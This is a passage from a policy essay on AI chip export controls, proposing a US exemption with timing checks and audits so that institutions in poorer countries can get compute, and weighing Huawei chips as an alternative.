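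Private companies make the chips and decide whom to supply first. A treaty could remove the need for a licence, but Nvidia might still fill an order from an American cloud company before one from Lilongwe. The agency would have a mandate to promote access as well as inspect, but Belfield does not say how much compute a poorer member would receive. To make the promise worth more than Article IV, governments would have to buy chips or reserve computing time themselves.

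Chips are also harder to verify than uranium because the same H100 can analyse crop diseases or help plan a cyber-attack. Power reactors commonly run on uranium enriched to about 5%, far below the level normally used in weapons, and inspectors can measure the difference. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, finds that the tools a treaty would need most, such as counters inside chips and cryptographic proof of what a developer trained, are the least mature. By one estimate that Ansari cites, counters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. A treaty signed today would have to start by counting chips and trusting much of what owners said about how they used them.

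Belfield sees it as an advantage that chips become outdated quickly, because a country that breaks the rules can't rely on a stockpile for long. But this is a disadvantage for a poor country waiting to join. A reactor can run for 60 years, so a two-year negotiation delays only a small part of its benefit. If a cluster is useful for five years, a two-year wait for chips of a fixed generation uses up 40% of that time.

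One of Belfield's ideas, exporting chips with slow connections to one another, could help poorer countries sooner. These chips are hard to combine for frontier training but can still run existing models and adapt small ones, so members could export them where they would not send ordinary chips. The slow connections would hardly affect a hospital in Kinshasa, but they would hinder a university training its own language model.

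### A draft exemption for development projects

The Bureau of Industry and Security could exempt small development projects without waiting for a treaty. A buyer would register once, and its supplier could ship when the bureau confirmed the registration. These terms are a proposal, and the numbers are debatable.

1. An institution could own up to 4 million TPP of chips under the exemption, or 252 H100s. A shared centre could own up to 16 million, or 1,010 H100s. All projects in one country could together own up to 32 million. The bureau would review these limits every year as chips improve.
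2. Universities, hospitals, charities and civilian public bodies in low-income and lower-middle-income countries could apply. A shared centre elsewhere would qualify if it reserved at least 40% of its hours for users from those countries. Military, police and intelligence bodies could not apply, nor could an organisation with an owner of 25% or more from the eight places, including China and Russia, whose remote users the January 2026 rule singles out.
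3. Every chip would answer a timing check within 60 days of shipment and once a week afterwards. If a chip missed two weeks in a row, the owner would have 14 days to explain before an auditor followed up.
4. An accredited auditor would make an unannounced visit in the first six months and at random times after that. The owner would also give the auditor a yearly list of the institutions that used the chips.
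5. For five years, the owner could not sell, lease or move the chips without permission. It could sell at most 10% of its hours to commercial customers, and none to customers from the eight places. After five years it could resell them only under the ordinary export rules.
6. The bureau would decide within 45 days, with one extension of 30 days if it gave a written reason. If it then failed to decide, the project could go ahead. For countries in D:5, the decision would instead pass to the Commerce Secretary, who would have 15 days.

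Unlike the small-order exemption of 2025, this draft includes checks after delivery and covers most countries in D:5, though it allows fewer chips. It would not override sanctions on particular people or organisations.

US export regulations already set a 90-day limit for resolving a licence application or referring it to the president. But several kinds of delay do not count toward the limit, such as time officials spend waiting for more information or for assurances from another government. The draft deadline would therefore help only if the bureau could extend it no more than once.

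Of the 74 poorer countries in the earlier table, 23 need a licence and are not among the eight places. In the worst case, all 23 would use their full allowances and lose every chip to smugglers, diverting about 46,000 H100s. That is around 60% of what Epoch AI's smuggling figure for Malaysia would buy, and less than 5% of the roughly one million H100s implied by the SemiAnalysis estimate for China. A more plausible loss of one-tenth would be about 4,600 chips, which is still serious, since INF Tech's training cluster had about 2,300 newer ones.

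The checks should make even that hard to repeat. Officials would learn of a missing chip within about four weeks if they acted on the alarms. Waiting for two missed answers in a row would prevent most false alarms. If each of 200 chips randomly missed 1% of its weekly checks, the university would see about 104 missed checks a year, but only about one case of a chip missing two in a row. Real network failures affect many chips at once, so an auditor would still need some judgement.

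A corrupt owner could leave all its chips in place and secretly rent them to a Chinese company. Timing checks would not catch this. An auditor might, by comparing the yearly list of users with payment and network records, but an owner willing to forge both would probably succeed for a while. The size limit protects better against this risk, which is the reason to set it low.

The effect on delay depends on the project. Waiting the maximum 75 days instead of nine months would cut the Indonesian regional centre's interest bill from $1.1 million to about $310,000. But the 10% cap would limit its commercial sales to about $2.2 million a year, compared with $11 million if it rented out half its chips. If it needed the larger income to repay its debts, it would have to apply for an ordinary licence.

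The change is larger for the hospital network in Kinshasa. Under current rules, officials would presume to refuse its application; with the change, it would get an answer within 90 days. An administration wary of armed groups in eastern Congo might well still refuse. The bureau could try the exemption first in countries outside D:5, such as Laos or Jordan, but the countries that need it most would then have to wait for the results.

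Checks are proportionally more expensive for small buyers. If a landmark server costs $25,000 a year and an annual auditor's visit costs $15,000, the checks would add $200,000 over five years. That is 2.5% of the price of a 200-chip cluster, but 62% of the price of eight H100s. For institutions with fewer than 32 chips, the bureau should therefore accept timing checks from a shared server and a video inspection every other year.

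### Chinese chips as an alternative

A country could avoid American checks by buying chips from China. So far, the public evidence is mostly of offers, few of them to poor countries. In 2025, Huawei offered its older Ascend 910B chips to customers in the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Thailand, in quantities in the low thousands, according to Advisor Perspectives (2025). It also offered remote access to a more advanced system in China. That year, a Malaysian minister announced a plan to install 3,000 Ascend chips, but Fortune (2025) reported that the government played it down within days.

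Egypt is the best test among lower-middle-income countries. In 2026 Huawei bid to supply it with 2,008 AI chips. Channel Insider's *Huawei Bids for Egypt AI Data Center as US Weighs Counteroffer* calls the bid small but a possible foothold for larger contracts in Africa and the Middle East. Egypt could avoid the wait for an American licence by buying from Huawei, but American law might still apply. The Next Web's *Huawei bid to build Egypt’s AI data centres, and Washington is scrambling* notes that the United States has warned of legal penalties for using certain Huawei chips without its approval.

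Huawei does not publish export prices for these chips, so a ministry has to ask for a quotation, but it can work out the most it should pay. Researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek found that Huawei's 910C performs 60% as well as an H100, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. If an installed H100 costs $40,000, a 910C would have to cost less than $24,000 installed to offer more computing for the money. The ministry should bid lower if the Chinese chips use more electricity or if its programmers have to rewrite software made for Nvidia's.

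If Egypt's 2,008 chips performed as well as the 910C, they would equal about 1,200 H100s. The draft exemption would not allow that many even for a shared centre, so an American competitor would still need an ordinary licence. A higher limit would help Washington compete for such projects, but it would also increase the number of chips that could go missing.

The Washington Examiner's *America's sanctions are now China's Huawei sales pitch* (2026) argues that American controls pushed Huawei to invest at home and that the company is now confident enough to export. The controls probably did give Huawei more Chinese customers. But a US official estimated in 2025 that it could make only 200,000 AI chips that year and that China would use all of them. Epoch AI reports that Huawei plans to put more computing power into each chip and connect more chips together, while Nvidia claims its new Rubin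 design delivers 5.4 times the performance per megawatt of Blackwell.

At this scale, Chinese exports slightly increase access to computing power and hardly weaken the main purpose of the controls. While production is short, every chip that Huawei sends to Cairo is one that a Chinese laboratory cannot use. Washington does lose influence over the buyer, including any say over who logs in. Remote access to Huawei's machines in China provides computing power without requiring chip exports, but the customer depends on Beijing instead of Washington.

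Competition could also loosen the American checks. Huizenga's text would let the Secretary waive them if three conditions were met: the checks placed an undue burden on American competitiveness, they were inconsistent with national security, and other export-control powers had not dealt with a sufficient volume of foreign chips that lacked such checks. A few thousand Huawei chips would hardly justify a waiver now, but a few hundred thousand might.

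For now, the benefits of this rivalry go mainly to countries that both sides want to win over. Egypt's project led American officials to discuss a counter-offer. A university in Laos that wants 30 chips is unlikely to get the same attention, so it has more to gain from a published exemption with a deadline.
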